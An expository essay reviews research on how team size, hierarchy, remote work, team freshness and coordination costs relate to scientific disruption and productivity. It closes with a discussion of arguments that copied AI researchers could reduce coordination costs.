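Whether larger teams have slowed science depends more on the size of the effect than on its sign. The average paper in science and engineering gained 1.6 authors between 1955 and 2000. Even with the largest of Leibel and Bornmann's 60 estimates, that increase would lower disruption by only about 2.5% of a standard deviation. Larger teams may still waste a great deal of their members' time, but citation scores give little reason to think bigger teams have made science much less original.

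## Team hierarchy, distance and familiarity

In a team of twelve, a smaller share of the members usually decide what to study than in a team of three. The larger team is also more likely to have members in different cities and to include people who have worked together before. Any of these differences could help explain why large teams score slightly lower on the disruption index, and a laboratory could change some of them without getting smaller.

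Nobody assigned scientists to these teams at random. Most of the evidence also uses the disruption index without holding reference counts constant, so it shares the index's flaws. Results based on other data, such as statements of who did what, deserve more weight.

### Who leads and who supports

*Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) used 89,575 contribution statements from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. It took the 25 most common activities and grouped those that the same people tended to report. One group, the lead roles, consisted of conceiving, designing, leading, supervising, coordinating, interpreting and writing. Most other activities, such as running experiments or commenting on drafts, counted as support. A paper's lead ratio is the share of its authors with a lead role.

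If the laboratory head and the microbiologist lead the softener project and the other three support them, the lead ratio is 2/5, or 0.4, about the average in these journals. If the chemist also helps design the experiment, the ratio rises to 0.6 and the same five people form a flatter team. The definition is generous because it counts anyone who wrote part of the paper as a leader. *Not Just Large* (2026), which applies the same ratio to teams in East Asia, mentions a stricter alternative that counts only people who conceived and designed the experiments.

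Most papers have no contribution statement, so Xu and his coauthors trained a program to estimate the lead ratio of 16.4 million papers from 1950 to 2015, using information such as each author's career length, earlier publications and place in the author list. They found that papers by flatter teams were less likely to develop existing work and more often combined topics that seldom appear together. These papers had fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. Supporting authors published more in flat teams, but lead authors published more in hierarchical ones, which gives lead authors a reason to build hierarchical teams.

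Only the first of these results uses the disruption index. For the second, Xu and colleagues measured unusual combinations from a paper's topic keywords, so its reference list doesn't affect that score. The two results are also separate findings, since *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) found, across 41 million papers, that those with more unusual combinations of references tend to be less disruptive.

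The patterns remained when Xu and colleagues compared papers by the same person and adjusted for field, team size, career age and funding. In a companion paper, *Quantifying hierarchy in scientific teams* (2022), they report that adding the lead ratio to their regression increased the explained variation in disruption by 167% and in novelty by 17%. Relative increases like these can look large when the regression explained little to begin with. Xu and colleagues also suggest that giving a supporting author a lead role may increase novelty more than changing the size of the team.

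The main weakness is the estimated ratio, which has a correlation of only 0.66 with the ratio from actual statements. The program's inputs include team size and the overlap between a paper's references and those in each author's earlier work. The estimate therefore depends partly on team size and partly on references, which are also used to calculate the disruption index. Even an exact lead ratio is hard to separate from team size, because a team of two with one leader scores 0.5 and a team of ten with one leader scores 0.1.

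Hierarchy has become more common. The share of teams with an estimated ratio below 0.5 rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015, and from 48% to 75% among papers with public funding. This might partly explain why small teams with government grants were no more disruptive than large ones in the 2019 study.

### Distance

In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) compared teams whose members all worked in one city with teams spread over two or more. They used 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. The share of papers with a disruption score above zero was 28% for on-site teams and 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart on average. For patents, the shares were 67% and 55%.

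Most of this gap disappears when they compare papers by the same people and adjust for field, period, team size, career age, mix of disciplines and closeness of the authors' networks. With these adjustments, the share falls from 20.4% to 19.5% for papers and from 58.2% to 56.5% for patents.

They look only at whether a score is above zero, so later papers that cite just the references cannot affect the result. A longer reference list can still lower the share, just as adding one popular guide made the softener paper's score negative.

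The study also found that about 0.40% of on-site papers introduced a new scientific concept, compared with 0.32% of remote ones, a measure that doesn't rely on citations. These are raw rates, and remote teams tend to be larger, so team size could explain part of the difference.

According to the contribution statements, 21,373 scientists who had worked in both kinds of team had, on average, a 63% chance of helping to conceive the research in on-site teams and a 51% chance in remote ones. Their chance of performing experiments hardly changed (42% and 43%). Authors with very different citation records were also less likely to conceive research together in remote teams, but the difference in their records didn't matter in on-site teams.

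The regressions also show how distance compares with team size. Each estimate below compares the same people, or the same pairs of people, in different teams.

| Outcome | Remote instead of on-site (percentage points) | Each additional author (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Paper has a disruption score above zero | −0.9 | −1.5 |
| Patent has a disruption score above zero | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| An author helps conceive the research | −5.4 | −3.6 |
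| Two authors both help conceive it | −2.0 | −2.5 |

Having one more author on a team is associated with a larger fall in disruption than having members in different cities. Large teams are more often remote, but distance alone does not explain their lower disruption scores.

Distance may not cause the change in roles, either. Suppose the only instrument that can measure the softener is in another city. The microbiologist would design the study, then recruit the chemist who runs the instrument to take measurements. The chemist would be a remote author with a technical role, but would have had the same role in the same city. Lin, Frey and Wu partly address this by comparing the on-site and remote papers of 15,294 pairs of scientists. The pairs conceived research together in 33.5% of the on-site papers and 28.3% of the remote ones. But a scientist who moves to another city usually has a new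 job and new projects too, which could explain some of the difference.

### New members and separate groups

Teams that have worked together for years may need less explanation and fewer meetings, but they may also run out of new ideas. *The critical role of fresh teams in creating original and multi-disciplinary research* (Zeng, Fan and colleagues, 2020) measured a team's freshness as the share of members who had not previously published with any of the others. It used 482,566 papers published in American Physical Society journals between 1893 and 2010.

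Teams with a larger share of new collaborators had higher disruption scores. Disruption fell with team size when every member had worked with at least one other before, but rose with size when all the members were new to each other. Teams of entirely new collaborators wrote 54% of two-author papers but only 4.6% of eight-author papers, so large teams might be less disruptive on average simply because few of them are new.

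That would be an important result, but it rests on few large teams. The data contain 6,965 papers with eight authors, and 4.6% of these is about 320. Zeng and colleagues got consistent results in computer science and chemistry, but they didn't adjust for reference counts. A second measure, the share of consecutive citing papers that have no reference in common apart from the team's paper, was also higher for fresher teams. This measure depends on citations, but not on the length of the team's own reference list.

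Freshness partly reflects inexperience, because anyone who has never published counts as new. Teams whose members had shorter careers were more disruptive, and *Beginner's Charm* (2025) found disruption highest in teams made up only of beginners. But when Zeng and his coauthors compared teams whose members had published similar numbers of papers, fresher teams were still more disruptive. They caution that a scientist may have an original idea first and then put together a new team to pursue it.

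Freshness also misses new collaborations between existing groups. If two pairs of long-standing partners form a team, its freshness is zero because all four people have worked with another member. In *Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) developed a measure that can detect such a merger. They link any two members who published together in the previous five years, then count the separate groups that result, including unlinked people as groups of one. Structural diversity is the number of groups divided by the number of members.

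The two pairs would score 2/4, or 0.5. In the softener team, suppose that the head, the microbiologist and the student have published together, and that the chemist and the statistician have worked with nobody else on the team. The five people then form three groups, so the team scores 3/5, or 0.6. If earlier papers connected everybody, the team would score 1/5, or 0.2.

Peng and his coauthors analysed 260 million papers from OpenAlex. Their outcome is the disruption index with a five-year citation window, in standard deviations from the average for the same field and year. The regression includes three relevant terms:

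- structural diversity, in standard deviations: +0.016
- the logarithm of team size: −0.031
- the two multiplied together: +0.017

The effect of team size therefore depends on diversity. At average diversity, it is −0.031 for each unit increase in the logarithm of team size. At one standard deviation above average, it is −0.031 + 0.017 = −0.014, less than half the disadvantage at average diversity. It reaches zero at about 1.8 standard deviations above average. A large team has to add whole new groups to keep its diversity score constant. A team of ten, for example, needs six separate groups to match the softener team's 0.6.

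All these effects are tiny. If the logarithm is the natural one, going from two authors to ten at average diversity lowers disruption by 0.05 standard deviations. The whole regression explains 1.4% of the variation between papers. Peng and colleagues don't adjust for reference counts or citations, and their short window tends to favour large teams. They report that diversity also predicts a separate index of novelty, which is some evidence that the association isn't only a product of the disruption index.

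To better test for cause and effect, Peng and his coauthors looked at computer science papers funded by the US National Science Foundation. In 2012 the foundation made more projects involving several institutions eligible for funding. The average number of separate groups in a team rose from 2.10 in 2010–2011 to 2.28 in 2012–2013, and disruption rose too. This is weak evidence, because there is no comparison group and many papers from 2012 must have come from grants won under the old rules. Peng's team itself treats the analysis as a robustness check.

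### A "synergy" factor made from team sizes

In *Synergy, not size*, an analysis of 14 million papers, Zheng and Hou (2025) attribute 75–85% of the association between team size and disruption in most fields to collaborative synergy, the net benefit of working in a team of a given size. They inferred this benefit from how common each team size is, assuming that scientists choose the sizes that work best, and did not observe any collaboration.

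For each field, they calculate the share of all author positions that belong to papers with g authors, called p(g). The synergy factor is

R(g) = z × g × p(g)

where z is a constant for the field, equal to 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Suppose that a field has 50 solo papers, 30 papers by two authors and 20 by three. These contain 50, 60 and 60 author positions, so the shares are 0.29, 0.35 and 0.35, and z is about 2.98. The synergy factor is then 0.88 for solo authors, 2.10 for pairs and 3.15 for teams of three. Nothing in the calculation depends on how well anybody worked together.

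Zheng and Hou then fit a smooth curve to these values and give each paper the value for its number of authors. Two papers by five chemists therefore get the same synergy score, however well each team worked together. The calculation doesn't use disruption scores, so the synergy score is separate from the outcome in that sense. But within a field it depends only on team size, so it cannot distinguish the effect of size from the effect of something that accompanies size. Zheng and Hou split the relationship between team size and disruption into a straight-line part and a curved part, and call the curved part synergy.

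The same problem affects their estimate of coordination costs, which describes how quickly the curve falls for larger teams. The estimate declined between 1960 and 2020, and they suggest that better communication technology made coordination easier. It would also have declined if scientists had needed larger teams for more complex equipment.

Their version of the disruption index counts a later paper as citing both a work and its references only if it cites at least five of those references. A paper with four references can therefore never get a negative score, so this version still depends on how many references a paper has. Zheng and Hou acknowledge that they inferred synergy instead of measuring it.

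### What a large team could change

The division of roles is the easiest feature to change. In the contribution statements that Lin, Frey and Wu collected, the share of authors who helped conceive the research fell from about 90% in teams of two to 40% in teams of ten. A large team could let more of its junior members help choose the question and design the study. There is fairly good evidence that large teams usually don't do this, but only suggestive evidence that their research would be more original if they did. Involving more people would also take more time, because ten people need longer than four to agree on a design.

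A team can also recruit newcomers or join with a group it has never worked with. Any benefit may be temporary, since the newcomers are no longer new after the first joint paper. Working with new people may also have a disadvantage, since *Freshness, Persistence and Success* (2025) describes research in which teams that kept working together became more successful, especially when their members differed in discipline or experience.

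Bringing everyone to the same city is harder, because the specialists a large team needs may live elsewhere. Doing so would probably raise the chance of disruptive work by only about one percentage point. Meeting in person just to plan the study might be cheaper, but Lin, Frey and Wu did not test this.

Several of these changes would make coordination harder. Strangers have to explain more to each other than old colleagues do, and Peng and colleagues expect separate groups to find it harder to communicate and agree. Yet new and structurally diverse teams have higher disruption scores. If coordination effort were the main reason large teams are more cautious, these teams should have been among the most cautious.

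## Coordination costs measured in projects and group experiments

Citations show how other researchers used a team's work, but not how much time its members spent explaining things to each other or waiting for each other. To measure coordination more directly, researchers have asked members of research projects how they worked together, counted the publications of laboratories of different sizes, and put strangers into teams and measured how much they got done.

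### Projects that span several universities

Cummings and Kiesler (2007) studied 491 collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation. They looked at what the investigators did to coordinate, especially dividing responsibility for tasks and sharing knowledge, and at what the projects achieved, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Projects that coordinated more achieved more, and projects with more universities coordinated less and achieved less.

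Cummings and Kiesler connected these results with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a relationship runs through an intermediate step. As an invented example, suppose that projects have on average 0.30 fewer outcomes for each additional university, but only 0.05 fewer among projects with equal amounts of coordination activity. Less coordination would then account for 0.25 of the 0.30, or about 83% of the shortfall. From their actual data, Cummings and Kiesler concluded that insufficient coordination explained why projects with more universities achieved less.

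On this account, the projects suffered from too little coordination. If the softener team's chemist worked at another university, the five members might drop their weekly meeting because it was hard to arrange. That would save five working hours a week but cause problems later, when the sample numbers didn't match.

This makes coordination costs hard to measure. Cummings (2018) reviews research on team size in *Science Policy Research Report* and describes an earlier study of 62 teams that he did with Kiesler. The larger teams held fewer meetings and did less to transfer knowledge, which he takes as a sign of higher coordination costs. That is reasonable if the members needed to meet and could not. But the number of meetings alone doesn't show this, because a team may also meet rarely when its members have divided the work so well that they have little to discuss.

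The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. A team whose project is going badly may stop holding meetings because it has nothing to report. Cummings himself classes both studies as weak evidence about causes.

Delay is easier to interpret than a count of meetings, because it is a cost in itself. *Building a Socio-Technical Theory of Coordination* (Herbsleb, 2017) looks back on studies of software projects at Lucent Technologies, some of which had developers at several sites. Work items that involved several sites also involved more people than comparable items at a single site, and the number of people strongly predicted delay. Distance itself was not directly associated with delay. More people probably meant more delay because each additional person is someone else to wait for. However, an unexpected difficulty could produce the same pattern, since it holds up the work and leads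 the developers to call in more colleagues.

### Larger groups with more disciplines

A group that adds members usually adds specialities too, and these may be harder to coordinate than the extra people. *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* (Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues, 2013) compared the publications and citations of 549 research groups before their projects started with those five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more, but each additional member added less in groups with members from more disciplines or institutions.

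*Smaller, More-Homogeneous Research Groups Are More Productive per Researcher* (Harvard Business Review, 2013) reports that in groups with several disciplines, published output per researcher averaged 42% lower in groups of thirteen than in groups of five. If each member of a group of five produces one unit, the group of thirteen produces 13 × 0.58, or about 7.5 units. The larger group has 160% more people but 51% more output, so each of the eight additional members adds about a third of what a member of the smaller group produces.

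In interviews, members of large, mixed groups complained that they did not know their colleagues well, lacked chemistry with them and had trouble communicating. Only some of these problems are coordination costs. The researchers had expected productivity to suffer partly because people identify less with a group whose members differ from them, and large groups need to pay more attention to motivating their members. A statistician who feels like a stranger on a project may put more effort into another one.

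### Output per member in British laboratories

Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, found that output per member was lower in larger groups, but they argue that inefficiency did not cause this.

Cook and colleagues wrote to 2,849 biologists who led research groups at British universities and asked how many people worked for them. The sample is the 398 who replied and had been at the same university for five years. Including the leader, their groups had 7.3 people on average and ranged from one person to 31. The leaders published an average of 22 papers each over five years.

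Larger groups published more papers, but not in proportion to their size. The number of papers rose with group size to the power 0.57, so a group twice as large published about 48% more papers, or 26% fewer per person. Size was a poor predictor of an individual group's output. It explained less than a fifth of the variation in the number of papers and about 2% of the variation in the average impact factor of the journals that published them.

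The lower output per person has two possible explanations. Members of larger groups may get in each other's way, in which case each additional member should add fewer papers than the one before. Alternatively, a group's leader may contribute more papers than any other member, which raises the average less as the group grows. Each additional member should then add the same number of papers.

Cook and colleagues found that a straight line fitted the data about as well as a curve:

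papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (members other than the leader)

The following table shows what this line implies for groups of different sizes.

| People, including the leader | Papers in five years | Papers per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 13.9 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 17.7 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 23.4 | 2.9 |
| 13 | 32.9 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 46.2 | 2.3 |

Output per person drops by 29% between a group of five and a group of thirteen, even though the thirteenth member adds exactly as much as the fifth. Some of the 42% drop in mixed groups could have the same cause, but it is hard to say how much, because those groups could have several senior investigators and may have added more as they grew.

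In these laboratories, a postdoctoral researcher added about 3.5 papers over five years and a doctoral student about 1.5, so experience seems to matter a lot. This supports the explanation based on the leader, who has more training than either and so plausibly adds even more.

The straight line does not rule out coordination costs. Cook and colleagues point out that the leader's contribution might decline as a group grows, which their data cannot show. Suppose the leader of a group of twenty spends so much time managing that she contributes four papers instead of ten. The group would still produce the same total of 46 papers if the other nineteen members averaged 2.2 each instead of 1.9, perhaps because her management helps them.

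The papers also include work with people outside the group, and they had 9.3 authors on average, more than the average group had members. To check whether this mattered, Cook and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the papers on which the leader was first or last author, the usual positions in biology for the person in charge. The power was almost the same, at 0.56.

Studies disagree about whether larger groups are less productive per person. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* (2017) reviewed 51 papers on the subject. Of the twelve that gave one overall result for research teams, three found diminishing returns to size, three found increasing returns, three found constant returns, two found that medium-sized teams did best, and one was unclear. Increasing returns were more common in studies of whole universities and institutes, appearing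 in nine of thirteen papers. A large university may benefit from shared equipment and services without having large teams.

### Why members complain while output rises

In his 2018 review, Cummings found that larger science teams produced more papers, patents and citations. No study in the review found that size reduced output or made no difference overall. But in smaller studies of how teams work together, members of larger teams reported worse coordination.

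*Collaboration structure, communication media, and problems in scientific work teams* (Walsh and Maloney, 2007), one of these smaller studies, surveyed scientists in experimental biology, mathematics, physics and sociology. According to Cummings, it covers 159 teams, and the larger ones had more problems with misunderstandings and cultural differences. He also cites research on teams outside science, where members of larger teams were less satisfied and participated less. The larger teams also relied more on impersonal coordination, which usually means plans and rules instead of conversation.

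Separating total output from output per person explains part of this contrast, which Cummings calls a puzzle. A team of fifteen can publish more than a team of five and still lose a lot of output to coordination. Cummings describes an official with $1.5 million left to spend who must choose between one team of fifteen and three teams of five. Knowing that a team of fifteen produces more than a team of five does not help her choose, because both options fund fifteen people.

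Such a comparison can depend heavily on the number of leaders. The line for British laboratories predicts about 37 papers in five years from one laboratory of fifteen people and about 53 from three laboratories of five. The whole difference arises because the three laboratories have three leaders instead of one. Cook and colleagues estimate that, for the same money, funding more leaders with small groups would produce more papers unless a postdoctoral researcher or student costs less than a fifth as much as a leader, which they think unlikely in Britain. They add that hiring more leaders would probably lower the average quality of leaders.

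Cummings expects the official's best choice to depend on the work. If members can work fairly independently, he thinks the team of fifteen will probably publish more because it can divide the labour. If they have to combine results from several disciplines or institutions, he expects the three small teams to do better. The study of 549 groups supports the second prediction, but no experiment has assigned research teams of different sizes to the same work. Cummings found no published study with strong evidence that a science team's size affects its output or coordination.

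#### Teams that disappear from the record

Most large studies include only teams that published something, so they miss teams that never wrote a proposal, didn't get the grant, split the money and worked separately, or never finished a paper. If coordination problems make these failures more common in large teams, the large teams that remain in the data will be unusually well coordinated, and the studies will underestimate the problems that come with size.

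The number of authors also doesn't show changes in membership. Cummings gives the example of a team that starts with five people, loses two before applying for a grant, gains two as a condition of the funding, loses two during the research and gains two while writing the paper. The paper has five authors, but nine people took part. The author list also doesn't show the work of explaining the project to each newcomer.

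A team's size may also be a result of its success rather than a cause, because promising projects attract people and unpromising ones lose them. Large teams may have an advantage with funders too. In a study of one grant competition, Cummings and Kiesler found that funded proposals had more members and more universities than unfunded ones that reviewers had rated equally good. Cummings suggests that evaluators may take size as a sign of quality.

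### Lost motivation and lost coordination

Experiments can avoid these problems because the researcher decides who works in which team and observes the teams that fail. Experiments can also distinguish between causes of poor performance.

Process loss is the psychologist Ivan Steiner's name for the gap between what a group could produce, given its members' abilities, and what it does produce. A group pulling on a rope can lose force in two ways. Its members may pull less hard because nobody can tell who is slacking (lost motivation), or they may all pull hard but at slightly different moments (lost coordination). An experimenter can isolate lost motivation by having one person pull alone while believing that others are pulling too. Because that person has nobody to coordinate with, any drop in force must come from reduced effort.

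The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better sample labels won't help if the softener project's statistician neglects the work because he will be fourth of five authors, and giving him more credit won't help if he is working hard on a table with the wrong labels.

Brainstorming is the best-known example of output lost to coordination in mental work. People working separately usually produce more ideas in total than the same number of people working together. In 1987 Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe tested whether this happens because only one member of a group can speak at a time. They controlled when people could speak, and those who had to wait for others to finish produced far fewer ideas. Diehl and Stroebe concluded that waiting explained more of the loss than laziness did. While waiting, a person may forget an idea, decide it isn't worth mentioning, or stop thinking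 of new ones in order to remember it.

Scientific American's *If You Want Creative Solutions, Keep Your Team Small* concludes from experiments on rope pulling and brainstorming that output per person declines with group size in both physical and intellectual work. Cummings is more cautious about applying these experiments to science. He considers research teams more like software or product development teams, which work together on a larger task for a longer time. A scientist with an idea can write it down and send it to a colleague, so waiting to speak probably reduces a research team's output much less than a brainstorming group's.

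### A crisis-mapping task with teams of up to 32

Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016), in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, gave teams a more realistic job. When Typhoon Pablo struck the Philippines in 2012, volunteers searched social media messages for reports of damage and mapped them for the United Nations. The researchers gave the same 1,567 messages to people recruited online, who had one hour to find reports of damage, classify them, locate them and check one another's entries.

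In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Eighteen people worked alone, and the rest formed 29 teams, including four each of 8, 16 and 32 people. Team members could see each other's entries and talk in chat rooms, but nobody told them how to organise themselves. Pay depended on both the team's result and each person's active time.

Mao and colleagues scored each team by comparing its map with a list of 49 events they had verified. The score, called F1, combines the share of the team's reports that are correct with the share of the 49 events it found, and a perfect map scores 1. If a team submits 40 reports and 20 of them match different events on the list, half its reports are correct and it has found 41% of the events, so it scores 0.45.

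Larger teams made better maps. The fitted curve flattens as teams grow, which would mean that each additional person added less, but the flattening was not statistically significant. Many members of the larger teams complained that there were too many people to coordinate and said that a smaller team would have been more effective, but they were wrong about the team's total performance. The largest teams did about as well in one hour as the original volunteers had done in twelve, although the volunteers had experienced leaders and established procedures.

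This is a reason to be cautious about surveys of research teams, since people may notice the effort of coordinating more easily than its benefits. They can also make the opposite mistake, as in studies Cummings cites from other settings, where people were bad at predicting what would happen if their team grew.

#### Less effort and fewer errors

People in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people who worked alone. They also spent about half as large a share of their effort on classifying events, which takes some thought, and a larger share on removing irrelevant messages, which may take only a click. Mao and colleagues interpret both differences as social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group.

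The measure of effort may also reflect some loss of coordination. Mao and colleagues counted each person's actions, including chatting, and weighted each type by the average time it took across the whole experiment. Someone who paused to read a colleague's entry before making a correction would complete fewer actions in the hour and so seem to be working less. The 30% is therefore better evidence of process loss in general than of laziness.

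To find out whether working together was worth this loss, Mao and colleagues combined the reports of people who had worked alone into artificial teams. At small sizes, the artificial teams usually scored higher than the real ones. At sixteen people or more, the real teams scored higher, averaging 0.535 compared with 0.348 for the artificial teams.

The artificial teams found more of the true events at every size, but their maps contained more mistakes as the teams got larger. Their scores peaked at about eight hours of combined work and then declined. Members of real teams could see and correct what others had reported, and they worked together more as teams grew. In the largest teams, the effective number of people contributing to each event was more than twice what it was for people working alone.

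The comparison is somewhat uneven because half of the large real teams had 32 people, while no artificial team could have more than 18, the number of people who had worked alone. The difference in size probably did not decide the result, because the artificial teams' scores were already falling and the best of the large real teams had only 16 people.

A more serious limitation is that nobody edited the combined reports. If one person had spent an hour removing duplicates and obvious errors, the artificial teams might have closed much of the gap in accuracy while keeping their advantage in finding events. The experiment shows that sixteen people who talk to each other can outperform sixteen who work independently, but independent workers with a good editor might do better than either group.

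### How the difficulty of the task matters

Crisis mapping combines easy and hard work, so it can't show which kind benefits more from a group. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) compared individuals and groups on tasks that differed in complexity. It defined complexity by the number of parts in a task and how much those parts depend on each other, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform...*.

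*Better together?*, a 2026 study of people working in groups online, varied the complexity of a room-assignment puzzle without changing the nature of the task. In the harder version, participants had to place nine students in six rooms while meeting eight constraints, such as not putting two particular students in the same room. Moving one student can then force a second and a third to move. With more students and constraints, each decision affects more of the others, but the participants need no additional expertise.

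Almaatouq and colleagues found that groups were more efficient than even the most efficient individual on complex tasks, but not on simple ones. They also estimated the gains and process losses from working together, and report that the balance between them depends on the task's complexity. One person can find the answer to a simple task while a group is still discussing how to start, but on a complex task, group members can try different approaches and notice each other's mistakes, which may make up for the time they spend talking.

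In an announcement from MIT Sloan, Almaatouq advises managers who want a workable solution as soon as possible to give a complex problem to a group and a simple one to people working independently. But a group that finishes first may still have used more total hours of work than one person would have.

The result does not necessarily contradict Cummings, who expects complex projects to favour small teams, because the two kinds of complexity are different. Everybody in the experiment could understand the whole problem, whereas Cummings has in mind projects that involve several disciplines or institutions, in which no member understands everything. The comparisons also differ. A group can be better than one person at a hard problem even if three groups of five are better than one group of fifteen.

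The experimental tasks are also much easier than research. Participants in *Better together?* rated the mental load of the harder puzzle at about 5 out of 9. They knew all the constraints of the room puzzle from the start, whereas researchers may discover theirs only partway through a project.

### Strangers for an hour and specialists for years

The crisis-mapping experiment's main advantage over the project studies is random assignment. People did not choose their teams, successful teams did not attract new members, and no team disappeared from the data because it performed badly. The researchers could therefore attribute differences in the maps to team size with some confidence, although there were only four teams of each large size.

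The experiment used a task that newcomers could do without special skills, so that people could be assigned at random. This also removed the main reason that research teams need several people, because no participant knew a method that took years to learn and had to be explained to the others. The members also shared a simple goal, worked under one pay formula and had no careers that depended on the order of their names. They worked together for an hour, which is too short to develop a settled division of labour like the one that the typhoon volunteers' organisation developed over several years.

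Research projects have all of these features, and some of their coordination costs take years to appear. In an hour-long task, two people who use different labels can sort out the problem in a chat room. In the softener project, the student and the chemist might not discover the mismatch until the student has used up the original samples. Project studies can capture such losses, since failed experiments and abandoned papers reduce what a project achieves. But it is hard to separate these losses from the effects of a difficult problem, a poor leader or bad luck.

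### Which costs have direct measurements

Some of the most direct evidence is about waiting. The Lucent studies measured delay in real projects, and Diehl and Stroebe varied how long people had to wait to speak and measured how many fewer ideas they produced. Both results come from settings outside science, so the days that the softener samples spend in the chemist's queue could do more or less harm than either suggests.

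For knowledge transfer, Cummings and Kiesler recorded coordination activities, and Walsh and Maloney recorded the misunderstandings that scientists remembered. An activity can take ten minutes or ten days, so these records can't be converted into hours. Publication data can't supply the hours either, because author lists don't include them.

Mao and colleagues could measure some of the damage from duplicated work and badly combined results because they compared every report with a verified list, which research projects don't have. Additional members were less productive in groups with many disciplines. Difficulty combining their results would explain this, but so would weaker motivation.

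Disputes over goals and credit have the least direct evidence. The surveys touch on them through reports of cultural differences, and the crisis-mapping experiment's pay formula largely removed them. Estimates of the total cost of coordination in research therefore depend mostly on output per person. In the British laboratories, this fell by a quarter with each doubling in size, but coordination may well have caused none of that decline.

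## The argument that copied AI researchers could avoid coordination costs

Members of human teams differ in what they know, what they want and when they work. Copies of one AI researcher would start with the same knowledge and aims, so several writers have argued that they would need much less effort to work together. These writers infer this from what software makes possible, not from measurements of teams.

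### Where the idea comes from

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, wrote about emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. An operator could save an emulation's state when it is rested and has just learned what a job requires, then start a fresh copy for each part of the job and delete each copy when it finishes. Shulman thought this might increase productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

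Saved states would also help keep the copies' motives aligned. Every copy of a saved emulation would start with the same loyalties, which the operator could test thoroughly before making more copies. Different experiences might later give the copies different values, but they could consent to being deleted before that happened. Shulman used the term "superorganism" for a group of emulations that would make such sacrifices for a shared aim.

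*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) extended the argument from emulated people to AI in general. A person needs two or three decades of upbringing and education before doing productive work, whereas an operator can copy a digital mind as soon as there is a computer to run it on. People also misunderstand each other because they attach different concepts to the same words, but copies would attach nearly the same ones. Large groups of selfish people struggle to produce anything that benefits all of them equally, because each member can leave the work to the others. Copies without self-interest would cooperate without enforcement.

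Sotala cautions that emulations of ordinary people might cooperate no better than people do today, and that several of these advantages depend on how easy digital minds are to understand and modify. Two later books discuss related possibilities. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses them under the name of collective superintelligence, and Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulated workers.

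Dwarkesh Patel's essay on fully automated firms argues that an owner can spread the cost of training an AI over thousands of copies, and so can afford to give it the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field. Patel also imagines a central AI that sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again." He was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

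Operators of language models can already do some of what Shulman described. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that new instances can start with identical weights (the numbers that make up the model) and identical contexts (the text in its working memory). They can also share code and experiment logs without first needing years of education. Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, thinks switching from human to machine researchers could produce a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work at once, but he does not expect the number to become unlimited.

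### Three ways to arrange AI researchers

These writers have different arrangements in mind, which would reduce different coordination costs. On the softener project, one system with broad knowledge could do all the planning, programming and analysis. The laboratory could instead run five copies that have separate working memories and send each other messages, or five copies that regularly merge what they have learned, so that each then has the knowledge of all five. The table shows how each design would affect the five kinds of coordination cost if it worked as intended.

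| Coordination cost | One broad system | Separate copies | Merging copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferring knowledge | Removes it | Reduce it | Nearly remove it |
| Disputes over goals and credit | Removes them | Reduce them | Reduce them |
| Waiting for each other | Removes it | Reduce it | Reduce it, but may have to wait to merge |
| Combining results | Removes it | Reduce it | Reduce it further |
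| Duplicated effort | Removes it | May increase it | Reduce it after each merge |

A single broad system avoids all five costs because it has no colleagues, but it gives up the speed of working in parallel. Five workers who split 100 days of work equally would finish in 20 days, so the system would have to work five times as fast as each of them to finish at the same time. Software may well be that fast at reading and programming. The comparison leaves out the people and equipment that AI workers may still have to deal with.

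#### Knowledge before and after copying

Broader knowledge reduces the need to communicate, which is a separate gain from communicating more easily. In Benjamin Jones's model of the burden of knowledge, a worker who covers the whole circle of expertise alone needs no team. If the same worker does the chemist's and the statistician's jobs, nobody has to explain the chemist's instrument to a statistician. Each person has to pay separately for an education in a second field, while the owner of an AI pays once for all its copies.

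But general training would not include everything the project needs. A model may know how such instruments usually behave without knowing that this one is unreliable below a certain concentration. It has to learn that from the chemist or by testing the instrument. Patel also expects AI workers to specialise a lot, because complex skills probably take up much of a model's capacity. If he is right, the specialists would again have to explain things to each other.

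Separate copies share their training, but not what each has learned since it started. Shulman's saved states can reduce this problem. One instance could spend a morning reading the laboratory's notebooks and questioning the chemist, and the operator could then copy it along with its context. All five copies would know about the fault without the chemist having to explain it again. But if one of them discovered the next day that a broth spoils the measurement, it would have to tell the other four.

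The operator could also delete those four and make new copies of the instance that made the discovery, but this would lose whatever the four had learned in the meantime. Copying a saved state therefore reduces coordination most when workers learn what they need early on and then do routine tasks. It helps less in much of research, where workers discover the important facts as they go.

Merging is supposed to solve this problem. Patel suggests that a central AI could absorb what its copies learn through written summaries, through the internal representations that a model computes with, or through changes to its weights. Summaries, like other messages, have to be written and read, and they leave things out. The other two methods might preserve more, but they would not settle disagreements. If one copy concludes from its flasks that the bacterium breaks down the softener and another concludes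 that it doesn't, a merged copy would have both sets of results but would still have to work out which conclusion is right.

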